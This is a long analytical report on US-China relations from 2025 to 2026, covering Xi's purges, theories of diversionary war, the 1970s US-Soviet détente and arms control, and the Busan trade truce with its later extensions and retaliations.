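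Weak demand at home also pushes Chinese companies to sell abroad. According to Xinhua, the capacity of cargo ships leaving China's major ports was 59.1% higher in October than a year earlier. China's heavy dependence on foreign customers gives it good reason to avoid another tariff war. But more exports also mean more of the cheap competition that Smith listed among the causes of the rivalry.

The timing also raises a doubt, because China's property slump began in 2021 and Beijing was not noticeably restrained over the next three years. It held large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, and in December 2024 it banned exports of several critical minerals to the United States.

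Xi also has political reasons for wanting quiet. On 24 November 2026, state media announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Communist Party's chief in Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026). The Politburo is the body of about two dozen people at the top of the party. The newsletter author Bill Bishop writes in *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026) that Chen is the fourth current member to fall. The other three are Zhang Youxia and He Weidong, who were the country's most senior generals, and Ma Xingrui, who used to run the Xinjiang region.

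The official charge against Chen is "suspected serious violations of discipline and law", the party's usual wording for corruption. Bishop admits, "We have no idea what got him in trouble." Shanghai is an important post, which Xi held in 2007 before he became party leader. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again*, wonder whether the investigation is connected to the Party Congress due in autumn 2027, where they expect Xi to get a fourth term as party leader. Xi may be removing people who could challenge him.

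The purges and the congress give Xi an added incentive to keep relations with Washington stable, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). That is a reasonable inference, since a crisis with the United States would be unwelcome in the year before a congress. It's less clear that Xi feels threatened, because removing four Politburo members in two years could mean either that he is insecure or that he is too secure for anyone to stop him.

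### Whether trouble at home makes states milder abroad

Smith's theory depends on governments with problems at home behaving better abroad. Many political scientists have suspected the reverse, that a leader in trouble will pick a fight with foreigners so that the public rallies behind the government. This is called the theory of diversionary war, and the standard example is Argentina's military regime, which seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis. Statistical studies of many countries have found mixed support for the theory.

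China's own record supports Smith better than diversionary theory does. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel (2005) examined all 23 of the People's Republic's territorial disputes. China had settled 17 of them, often with substantial concessions. Fravel found that its leaders were more likely to compromise when they faced internal threats to the regime, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

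Fravel shows that China's border compromises followed the 1959 revolt in Tibet, the instability after the Great Leap Forward (Mao's disastrous industrialisation campaign), the 1989 Tiananmen protests and separatist violence in Xinjiang. After the Tibetan revolt, for example, China settled its borders with Burma and Nepal. Settling a border helps a threatened government because the neighbour is then less likely to shelter rebels, and the government can use its troops and money at home.

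Fravel's finding gives Smith's argument a mechanism, but it's a stretch to apply it to the United States. The crises in the study were revolts and challenges to Communist rule, which are different from a property slump or a corruption investigation that Xi himself controls. Most of China's neighbours were also weaker than China and wanted a recognised border, which it could give them. Washington's main complaints are about trade, technology and military power. Taiwan, the territory most likely to cause a war, is among the disputes that China never settled.

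Even during internal trouble, China was aggressive towards some rivals. In October 1962, while still recovering from the famine that the Great Leap Forward had caused, it went to war with India over their border. Chinese leaders believed that India was taking advantage of China's weakness. This matters for the present calm because a preoccupied government may accept a quiet rival but still hit back at one that seems to be exploiting its problems.

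Hal Brands and Michael Beckley expect trouble from the kind of slowdown that Smith thinks has calmed China. They argue that a country is most dangerous when its power is close to its peak and its leaders can see the decline coming. Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, cite Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, which covers the past 150 years, Beckley (2023) argues that rapid growth gives such a country the means to challenge others, and a long slowdown then gives it a motive to act aggressively in the hope of restarting its rise. He defines a peaking power as one whose boom has slowed but not yet stopped, and China's growth of 4.5% after decades of much higher rates fits that definition.

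Smith once took this idea seriously. Reviewing the two men's book *Danger Zone* in Noahpinion's *Book Review*, he wanted someone to test the idea against data on past wars, but thought it "extremely prudent" to worry in the meantime. In his later essay, he argues that the same slowdown has the opposite effect.

Critics of Brands and Beckley dispute different parts of their case. Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomed their attention to China's levelling off but rejected their analogy with the years before the two world wars. *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power*, an essay from Stanford University's APARC, disputes the claim that China has peaked and predicts that it will remain the world's second-largest economy, or at worst the third, even as its population shrinks. If Chinese leaders agree, they have far more reason to wait than to gamble now, which is close to Ryan Hass's view that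 both sides are buying time.

Fravel and Beckley may both be right, because they studied different kinds of trouble. The leaders Fravel studied feared losing control of the country within months or years and needed help from their neighbours. Those Beckley studied were secure in power but saw their country's prospects fading. Xi's position in 2026 looks more like the kind Beckley described, which counts against Smith's argument. So far, though, Xi has acted more like the leaders in Fravel's study. China has not attacked Taiwan, and it has kept several of its export restrictions suspended. A year or so of restraint can't refute Beckley, whose argument concerns a whole decade, and fear of American economic retaliation could also explain that restraint.

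None of this research explains the American half of the pause. Diversionary theory raises the question of whether Trump hoped a war with Iran would rally Americans behind him. If he did, it failed. His approval was down to 33% in St. George's July report and fell further before the midterms.

### Medeiros's forecast of a snapback

Evan Medeiros worked on Asia policy at the National Security Council under Barack Obama and now teaches at Georgetown University. He agrees with Smith that American policy changed, and dates the change to autumn 2025. But he thinks only the United States stopped competing. He calls this a "time-out" that China could use to overtake the Americans economically, technologically and geopolitically.

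As evidence he cites Trump's approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and his removal of officials who had wanted tighter technology controls. Medeiros also says that Trump's national security and defence strategies did not discuss China as a strategic rival. Hass reads the security strategy differently. Medeiros grants that Washington continued to compete over rare earths. The administration hoped to end its dependence on Chinese supplies within one or two years, while most experts thought it would take at least five. By his account, then, the United States was still preparing for a conflict even though it had stopped trying to slow China down.

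Medeiros thinks such a calm can't last, because the two countries' interests still conflict and American politicians of both parties know it. He expects fear of falling behind to grow as the calm goes on, until the United States abruptly returns to a tougher policy, which he calls a "snapback". He named three ways it might start. A heavy Republican defeat in the November 2026 midterms could lead Trump to take a hard line on China to win back his base, as he did in 2020. Democrats could attack Trump for being weak on China. Or Trump could decide that the Chinese were manipulating him.

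The predicted heavy defeat came on 3 November. Within two weeks the Commerce Department filed its rule on chips in overseas data centres. Medeiros had expected Washington not to pursue this kind of technology denial in 2026, so by his standard the rule was a real change. The defeat also gave momentum to the China hawks in Washington, according to The Straits Times.

The newspaper also mentions press reports about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an alleged Chinese spy, which strengthened the hawks' case at the same time. A complicated regulation usually takes longer than two weeks to write, so officials had probably started on the rule before the vote. The election may have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

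Trump himself did not turn against China. He was as friendly as ever with Xi in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, and was due to see him again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida. He also lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back as chief executive. Huang is one of the most prominent American supporters of selling advanced chips to China, and Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official who follows China, told The Straits Times that Beijing would see his return as "a huge victory".

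The comparison with 2020 is imperfect because Trump was then running for re-election during a pandemic that had begun in China. The Constitution doesn't allow him to run in 2028, so he has less to gain from hostility to Beijing, even if most MAGA voters would welcome it.

Beijing did not treat the rule as the end of the calm. The Commerce Ministry complained that the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November, a few days before its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire, the ministry extended it. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told the newspaper that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was showing "some patience". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University warned that Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch" if the next chip restriction went further.

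Medeiros was therefore right that tougher policy would follow a Republican defeat but, so far, wrong that Trump would lead it. The events of those weeks also count somewhat against Smith's argument, because a country that has put its rivalry aside doesn't tighten its technology controls. But if the competition had fully resumed, China would probably have let its suspension of mineral export restrictions lapse, since that would have punished the United States without any new measure.

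It is too early to judge the Democrats, whose new majorities take their seats in January 2027. They could easily attack Trump on national security by criticising his chip sales to China, but their voters may not reward it. In the Kafura survey, 72% of liberal Democrats and 64% of moderate and conservative ones preferred cooperation with China. Medeiros predicted that the United States would return to strategic competition "in some way, shape, or form" but set no date, so a calm 2027 would not prove him wrong. It would count more against his prediction if the new Congress did nothing about the H200 sales.

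## The US-Soviet détente of the 1970s

Evan Medeiros expects the present calm between the United States and China to snap back into rivalry, while Niall Ferguson hopes a détente can keep the second Cold War from turning hot. The United States and the Soviet Union had their own détente from about 1969 to 1979. Some of the archives have since opened, so historians can compare what the two governments told each other with what they were building then.

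### Why both governments wanted it

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam. The war had divided the country, and Congress was reluctant to fund new weapons. The Soviet Union, which had backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, was quickly building long-range missiles. By the end of 1970 it had 1,361 land-based long-range missiles and the United States had 1,054, according to Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to slow that build-up by agreement and to get Moscow's help in ending the Vietnam War. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, they cared less about the details of an arms deal than about having one before the 1972 election campaign.

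The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted Western grain, loans and technology because Soviet farms could not reliably feed the country and its industry was falling behind in computers. He also faced a second enemy in China, whose troops fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes a senior Soviet officer who later recalled three General Staff exercises in the Far East for every one in the West, and reports that Soviet officials sounded out foreigners about a possible strike on China's nuclear sites. Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 gave Soviet leaders reason to fear that their two rivals would join forces.

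Zilinskas repeats a remark that Brezhnev supposedly made to the Politburo in 1971: "We need their credits, their agriculture, and their technology." Brezhnev went on to promise massive military programmes and a return to a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. If the quotation is genuine, he was buying time, as Ryan Hass thinks Washington and Beijing are doing now. But he was answering colleagues who opposed détente, so he had a reason to sound tougher than he was.

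### What they agreed

Most of the important agreements date from 1972. In April the two governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. In May Nixon went to Moscow and signed two accords from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known together as SALT I. The first, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A country that could stop a retaliatory strike might be tempted to strike first, so both agreed to remain vulnerable to one.

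The other accord, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as "a holding action" that gave negotiators time to work on a broader agreement. The two governments also adopted rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, signed a trade agreement and promised not to seek "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense. In 1975 they joined 33 other states in signing the Helsinki Final Act, which recognised Europe's borders as inviolable and included commitments on human rights.

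The rivalry continued in other areas during détente. Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, about two weeks before he signed SALT I, and Brezhnev still received him. In *U.S.-China Relations*, Kupchan uses the episode to show how far the two governments kept nuclear weapons separate from their other disputes.

### Launchers and warheads

The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that each fire one missile. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Détente* reported that the United States could have 1,054 on land and 710 on submarines, against 1,618 and 950 for the Soviet Union. American negotiators accepted the smaller numbers because their country led in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit. Launchers were also easy to count by satellite.

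But engineers had developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. A government could obey the freeze and still threaten several times as many targets by replacing old missiles with new ones in the same silos. American officials were counting on this. *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of briefing notes from the month of the signing, projected that MIRVs would increase the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without adding launchers.

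Norris and Cochran's year-end estimates show what happened next.

| | US, 1972 | US, 1979 | USSR, 1972 | USSR, 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,050 | 2,391 |
| Warheads on missiles | 4,028 | 7,232 | 2,005 | 6,003 |
| Warheads per launcher | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| All strategic warheads, including those on bombers | 7,873 | 10,800 | 2,573 | 6,571 |

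The number of American missile launchers didn't change. The Soviet Union added submarine tubes, which the agreement allowed if it scrapped older launchers. Its land-based launchers fell from 1,547 to 1,398, but the warheads on them rose from 1,547 to 4,186. The increase in American warheads had begun before the signing. When the talks opened in November 1969, the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads of all kinds, less than half its total ten years later.

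These numbers are uncertain, especially for the Soviet Union, because Norris and Cochran assumed that each missile carried its full load. The Pentagon published lower figures for both countries, but they show the same trend. Between mid-1972 and the start of 1980, its count rose from 5,700 to 9,200 for the United States and from 2,500 to 6,000 for the Soviet Union.

Bad timing helped keep MIRVs out of the agreement. The talks were due to open in autumn 1968, but Washington postponed them after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. During the delay the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. The Americans then had a lead to protect, and the Soviets would not accept a test ban that would have stopped them from catching up. They deployed their first MIRVs in 1974, on missiles big enough to carry heavier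 loads than the American ones.

MIRVs also made a surprise attack look more rewarding. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each silo it destroys. A missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos, with two warheads aimed at each. By the late 1970s American analysts feared that the Soviet Union could destroy about 90% of America's land-based missiles by firing only 210 of its own. At ten warheads each, those missiles would carry 2,100 warheads, or about two for every American silo. *SALT II*, an official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, concludes that the SALT agreements made the arms race worse because they allowed both sides to add MIRVs and improve accuracy.

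The Soviet build-up was real, but Americans exaggerated what it could do. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of a Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev, to check the American estimates. US intelligence thought that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In Soviet tests the figure was 350 to 400 metres, a large difference when the target is a concrete silo. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union's ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what US intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. Soviet leaders had also decided to put their new missiles in stronger silos, so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate.

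That shows how easily a rival can mistake preparations to survive an attack for preparations to start one, though it doesn't prove that Soviet aims were peaceful. According to the official history, the US Air Force thought the danger to its missiles was "grossly overdrawn", but it also had an interest in defending them.

### The secret biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union cheated far more seriously on biological weapons. In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty with on-site inspections. Nixon endorsed the British draft that November, when he ended the American offensive programme, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators later removed the inspections and a ban on research from the text. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the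 treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme.

The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines and medicines. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime production, and together could have begun making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. Soviet scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to try to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons, though the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of older strains. The whole offensive programme was illegal from 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Western governments learned its true size only after a laboratory director defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in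 1992.

Zilinskas gives several reasons why Moscow took such a risk in the middle of détente. Officials told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans had only pretended to stop, and many of them may have believed it. The General Staff worried about a war with China as well as one with the United States. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the military could get it. A line attributed to him, "offer one weapon and you'll get full support," may be apocryphal, as Zilinskas admits.

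American deception may have made the distrust worse. Until mid-1971 a double agent fed Moscow false reports that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the reports did not affect the decision, but the relevant documents remain secret, so nobody can be sure.

Leitenberg found that the programme's delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, which left Europe and China as the likely targets. The programme's growth therefore shows that Moscow kept preparing for war during détente, but it is weaker evidence that Moscow planned to defeat the United States in particular.

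### Grain, credits and machine tools

In 1972 the Soviet Union bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop at prices the US government subsidised. American food prices jumped, and critics called the deal "the great grain robbery". Nixon and Kissinger hoped that trade would give Moscow something to lose if it misbehaved.

Technology exports caused a longer argument. The United States and its allies restricted the sale of militarily useful goods to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, but détente brought pressure to approve more exports. In 1972 the Nixon administration let a Vermont company sell the Soviet Union more than 160 machines for grinding tiny, very precise ball bearings. Opponents later said the bearings had gone into missile guidance systems and made Soviet missiles more accurate.

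Podvig's data only partly fit that charge. The Soviet Union had begun developing its first MIRVed missiles by 1970, before the sale, and they were not very accurate. The improved versions, begun in 1976, were much more accurate, so the machines could have helped. But Soviet designers were working on guidance anyway, and better accuracy alone doesn't show whose machines produced it. In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel recommended focusing export controls on design and manufacturing knowledge, because a buyer who learns how to make a product no longer depends on the seller.

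Congress caused the open break over trade. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted détente, led a campaign to withhold normal tariffs and government credits from communist countries that restricted emigration. He objected to the Soviet treatment of Jews who wanted to leave. Congress passed the restrictions at the end of 1974, and within weeks Moscow abandoned the 1972 trade agreement. The Soviet Union had lost much of what it wanted from détente while the arms talks were still going on.

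### How it collapsed

The two governments never agreed on what détente forbade. Moscow thought it could still support revolutions in poor countries, while many Americans thought the Soviets had promised restraint. In October 1973, when Brezhnev threatened to send troops to the Middle East during the Arab-Israeli war, Nixon's advisers put American forces on worldwide alert. In 1975 the Soviet Union helped Cuba send troops to Angola. By March 1976 the word "détente" had become so unpopular that President Gerald Ford stopped using it in his election campaign. In 1977 the Soviet Union helped Cuba send troops to Ethiopia.

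Weapons left out of the agreements also caused trouble. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads. SALT did not cover it because it could reach Western Europe but not the continental United States. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to station new American missiles in Europe while offering talks.

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev had signed a second treaty, SALT II, that June. It would have limited each country to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association, and unlike SALT I, it also restricted MIRVs. Then Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December. In January 1980 Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, which it never held.

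Some of the restraint survived the collapse of détente. Norris and Cochran note that in 1985 Ronald Reagan's administration announced that it would dismantle a missile submarine to stay within SALT II's limits, although the treaty had never come into force and Reagan had campaigned against it.

### Did détente prevent a war?

Ferguson believes that détente "kept the first Cold War cold" and gave the United States time to recover from Vietnam. The 1973 crisis partly supports him. Brezhnev did not answer the American alert with one of his own, and the two governments, which by then talked regularly, jointly backed a ceasefire. But they had also avoided war in 1962, long before détente, and did so again in the tense early 1980s. Fear of nuclear retaliation explains all three outcomes. Détente probably lowered the risk of an accident or a misunderstanding, but nobody can say by how much.

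Paul Nitze was a more formidable critic than most because he had represented the Defense Department in the SALT delegation. He resigned in 1974 and argued that the agreements were letting the Soviet Union move towards an ability to fight and win a nuclear war. He feared that Moscow could destroy America's land-based missiles and still have enough weapons left to deter the president from striking back. There is some support for his complaint in the warhead numbers, since the United States had about three times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union in 1972 but only 1.6 times as many in 1979.

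It's much less clear that SALT caused this. The Soviet Union was going to build MIRVs with or without an agreement, and according to the 1972 briefing notes, the United States had no plans to add land-based launchers anyway. Nitze's scenario also required Soviet missiles to be more accurate than they were, and American submarines would have survived the attack.

Both sides gained from détente. The Soviet Union got grain, machinery and recognition as an equal. The United States left Vietnam, improved relations with China and drew Egypt away from Moscow. Soviet and East European dissidents used the human rights promises in the Helsinki agreement against their own governments. The United States made better use of the time. If Brezhnev did expect to be ready for a bolder foreign policy by the mid-1980s, he was wrong. By then the Soviet economy was stagnating, and Mikhail Gorbachev was looking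 for a way out of the arms race.

### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

US-Soviet relations in the 1970s look similar to US-China relations today, in that both combine summits and trade deals with a military build-up. The two superpowers had a détente rather than a postponed rivalry, because they acted with more restraint in some areas but kept their aims and went on arming. Agreements alone are also a poor measure of a calm period, since the Interim Agreement held while the arsenals it was meant to restrain grew.

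AI could easily produce the same problem. Under a limit on the number of chips in a data centre, developers could still use better algorithms to get more out of each chip, much as MIRVs let each side put more warheads on the same number of launchers. SALT II partly solved this for missiles by counting every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had released in a test of that type. Each side could observe the other's tests from a distance. A similar rule would be harder to apply to AI, because developers can test their models indoors and improve them afterwards.

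The biological weapons ban may therefore be a better guide to AI than SALT is. A laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, just as an AI model can repair a security flaw or exploit it, and a photograph of the building won't show which. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology and hard to detect. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful even when it shows what won't work. On that view, the fact that the Soviet Union hid its programme for two decades is a good reason not to rely on a ban without inspections.

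The parallel fails most clearly on trade. US-Soviet trade reached about $4.5 billion in 1979, one of its best years, while Kupchan puts US-China trade in goods at roughly $410 billion. Companies in the US and China therefore have a stake in good relations. Kupchan is nearly right that no such private interests existed in the Soviet case. American farmers were an exception and helped persuade Reagan to lift Carter's grain embargo in 1981, when relations were otherwise terrible. US-China goods trade has fallen by 28% since 2016, however, and Kupchan expects the calm to weaken as the two economies separate.

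Nixon could exploit the hostility between Moscow and Beijing. The American Spectator's *Nixon, Not Kissinger, Was the Architect of 'Detente'*, a reply to Ferguson, points out that China and Russia are now closer to each other than either is to the United States. Washington has no partner of comparable size whose friendship would alarm Beijing as much as China's alarmed Brezhnev.

Private companies played little part in the arms talks of the 1970s. They built American missiles, but the government was their only customer and could cancel an order. AI companies have millions of other customers and compete with one another and with foreign rivals, so a promise between two presidents would not bind them without new laws or contracts. They also know things about their models that officials don't, which is why Kupchan wants current and former industry experts to contribute to the US-China working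 group on AI. In the SALT talks, by contrast, the Soviet military kept information about its weapons from its own civilian colleagues, and a Soviet general once asked the Americans not to discuss those weapons in front of them.

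## The US-China trade truce, October 2025 to December 2026

The present calm between the United States and China depends on a trade deal, although trade was one of the first parts of the US-Soviet détente to fail. In Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend many tariffs and export restrictions for a year, and their governments have since extended most of the arrangement to 10 January 2027. Very little of it is permanent, and either government can revive most of its own measures by letting the suspensions expire.

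### How rare earths forced the bargain

The crisis that led to Busan began on 30 September 2025, when the US Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule. Until then, a Chinese company on the Entity List could keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The rule extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. According to Ryan Hass's Brookings essay, Beijing believed that Trump and Xi had already agreed not to aggravate economic tensions, and that new export controls from the Commerce Department had undone that understanding.

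On 9 October China announced export controls that would have required foreign manufacturers to get a Chinese licence to ship many products containing even a trace of Chinese rare earths. American rules similarly cover some chips made abroad. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but this was a weaker threat. Importers can pay a tariff and pass on some of the cost, whereas a factory without magnets has to stop making motors, and no other country could refine enough rare earths to replace China's.

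Both governments also faced a deadline of 10 November, when the August truce would lapse. American tariffs would then have risen to 145% and Chinese tariffs to 125%, which trade analysts considered close to a total embargo, according to To Vima. In Busan each side suspended its newest restrictions, which were the October controls for China and the Affiliates Rule for the United States. Hass sees this as part of a larger change, in which the Trump administration came to offer concessions on export controls to secure trade deals. Earlier governments had treated the controls as security measures that were not negotiable.

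### What each government suspended

The fullest American account of the terms is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

| Subject | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Suspended the rare earth controls of 9 October; promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspended the Affiliates Rule |
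| Tariffs | Suspended most of the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025 | Cut its fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10%; kept the higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended, with 10% still in force |
| Companies | Suspended the blacklisting of some American firms; promised to end investigations of American chip companies | No matching item |
| Shipping | Suspended port fees on American-linked ships | Suspended port fees on Chinese ships |
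| Purchases and drugs | Promised to buy 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year from 2026 to 2028, and to stop shipping certain fentanyl ingredients to North America | No matching item |

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, judged that the deal put trade relations roughly back where they had been before the April 2025 tariffs.

The White House made the Chinese concessions sound more lasting than they were. It announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls on rare earths, but China's Commerce Ministry spoke only of a one-year pause in the October controls, as Supply Chain Dive reported. The White House also claimed that China would suspend all its retaliatory tariffs since March, but China kept a 10% tariff. It is also unclear which older controls the general licences would lift. The White House text refers to controls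 imposed since 2023, while The Japan Times (2025), reporting on the same fact sheet, gave the dates as April 2025 and October 2022.

The licences did not end the shortages. In May 2026, more than six months after the Busan meeting, the White House announced that China would address American concerns about supplies of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium.

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and announced a two-month extension to give negotiators time to see whether they "could do a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Each government then had to renew its own measures. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), on 9 November Beijing renewed the suspension of a 24% tariff, the waivers for critical minerals, the pause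 on port fees, and relief for 11 American firms on one blacklist and 16 on another. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

A one-year truce followed by a two-month one makes it hard for companies to plan. It suits the negotiators better, because they can use each new deadline to remind the other side what it could lose.

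### Aircraft, farm goods and committees

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and trade was the easiest subject on which to show results. In Beijing in May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion a year of American farm goods until 2028, in addition to the soybeans. The two leaders also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* noted no apparent breakthrough on the tariff truce.

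Xi's state visit to Washington in September brought the two-month extension and a plan for reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, apparently for each side, since AsiaOne puts the total at $60 billion. China's proposed cuts were mostly on farm products, and it agreed to buy American coal in 2027 and 2028, equal to about 2% of its yearly coal imports, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, described personal diplomacy without big economic breakthroughs. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta among the eight results. David Sacks, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit*, thought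 the visit might have set "a new low for substance".

The Shenzhen meeting in November lasted an hour and added little on trade. The Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and a farm deal would also help Trump in rural states after the midterms.

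Purchases like these are weak evidence that a rivalry has eased. The Soviet Union bought American wheat in 1972 while adding nuclear warheads, and China needs aircraft and animal feed regardless of its relations with Washington. The purchases are also easy to undo. Liu points out in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that China can delay orders or quietly revise them, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry called the May results preliminary. Bessent said that by September China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm goods.

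Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives more weight to the boards, because a standing committee can catch a dispute before it becomes a crisis. But the Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods", the part of the trade that the two countries were least likely to fight over. Its remit probably excludes advanced chips, AI and military technology, along with the surplus factory capacity behind China's export boom.

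### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

In May 2026 both governments said they would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". To Americans, "strategic stability" suggests arms control, where it means that neither nuclear power would gain by striking first. The White House tied the phrase to "fairness and reciprocity" and followed it with a list of deals.

The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave it a much wider meaning. As Liu reads Wang's explanation, stability requires the two countries to keep competition within "proper limits", and the United States to respect China's political system and "core interests". Wang also based it on the three joint communiqués of 1972 to 1982, in which the two governments set out their positions on Taiwan. Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the "most important issue" between them, but the American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

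If Washington sells missiles to Taiwan or restricts another kind of chip, it breaks the Chinese version of the understanding but not the American one. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* predicted in the spring that Chinese officials and media would treat any unwelcome American act as a violation of a supposed consensus. The Commerce Ministry made that complaint about the chip rule in November.

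In 1997 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced a similar slogan, a "constructive strategic partnership". A Chinese delegation came to the United States soon afterwards to find out what it meant, and the ChinaFile essay is by the person who interpreted for them in Washington, New York and Disney World. The delegation went home without an answer. In 2013 Xi proposed a "new model of great power relations", which the Obama administration declined to adopt.

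By September the wording had moved a little towards Beijing. Xinhua reported that the two sides would build their relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", with respect now listed first. The title of the White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), includes only fairness and reciprocity. Neither version commits either country to stop competing. The Chinese version includes a request that the United States stop describing the relationship mainly as a competition. If Washington agreed and meant it, its stated aims would change.

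### Retaliation during the truce

The two governments kept acting against each other in areas the truce did not cover. In the months after Busan, Washington tightened its technology controls and sanctioned Chinese companies for trading in Iranian oil, according to *The U.S.-China Superpower Stalemate* (2026) by Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. Beijing ordered Chinese refiners not to comply with American sanctions, the first order of its kind.

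In June 2026 the Pentagon added dozens of names to its list of "Chinese military companies", including the technology groups Alibaba and Baidu. China responded on 22 June by barring its exporters from sending dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to ten American companies, and barring its government agencies from buying the products of 46. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) cites analysts who considered the response largely symbolic. American law already forbids firms such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon from selling weapons to China, so they lost little from a Chinese procurement ban. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026), however, describes the response as one of the most significant escalations since Busan, because the ten companies denied dual-use goods included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are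 central to the American effort to do without Chinese rare earths.

The next round came on 5 August, when China tightened export controls on drones and their components, put six American entities on a countermeasure list and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. China was responding to restrictions that the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, had placed on Chinese companies. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the measures "overall restrained" and said they reflected a wish to keep economic relations stable.

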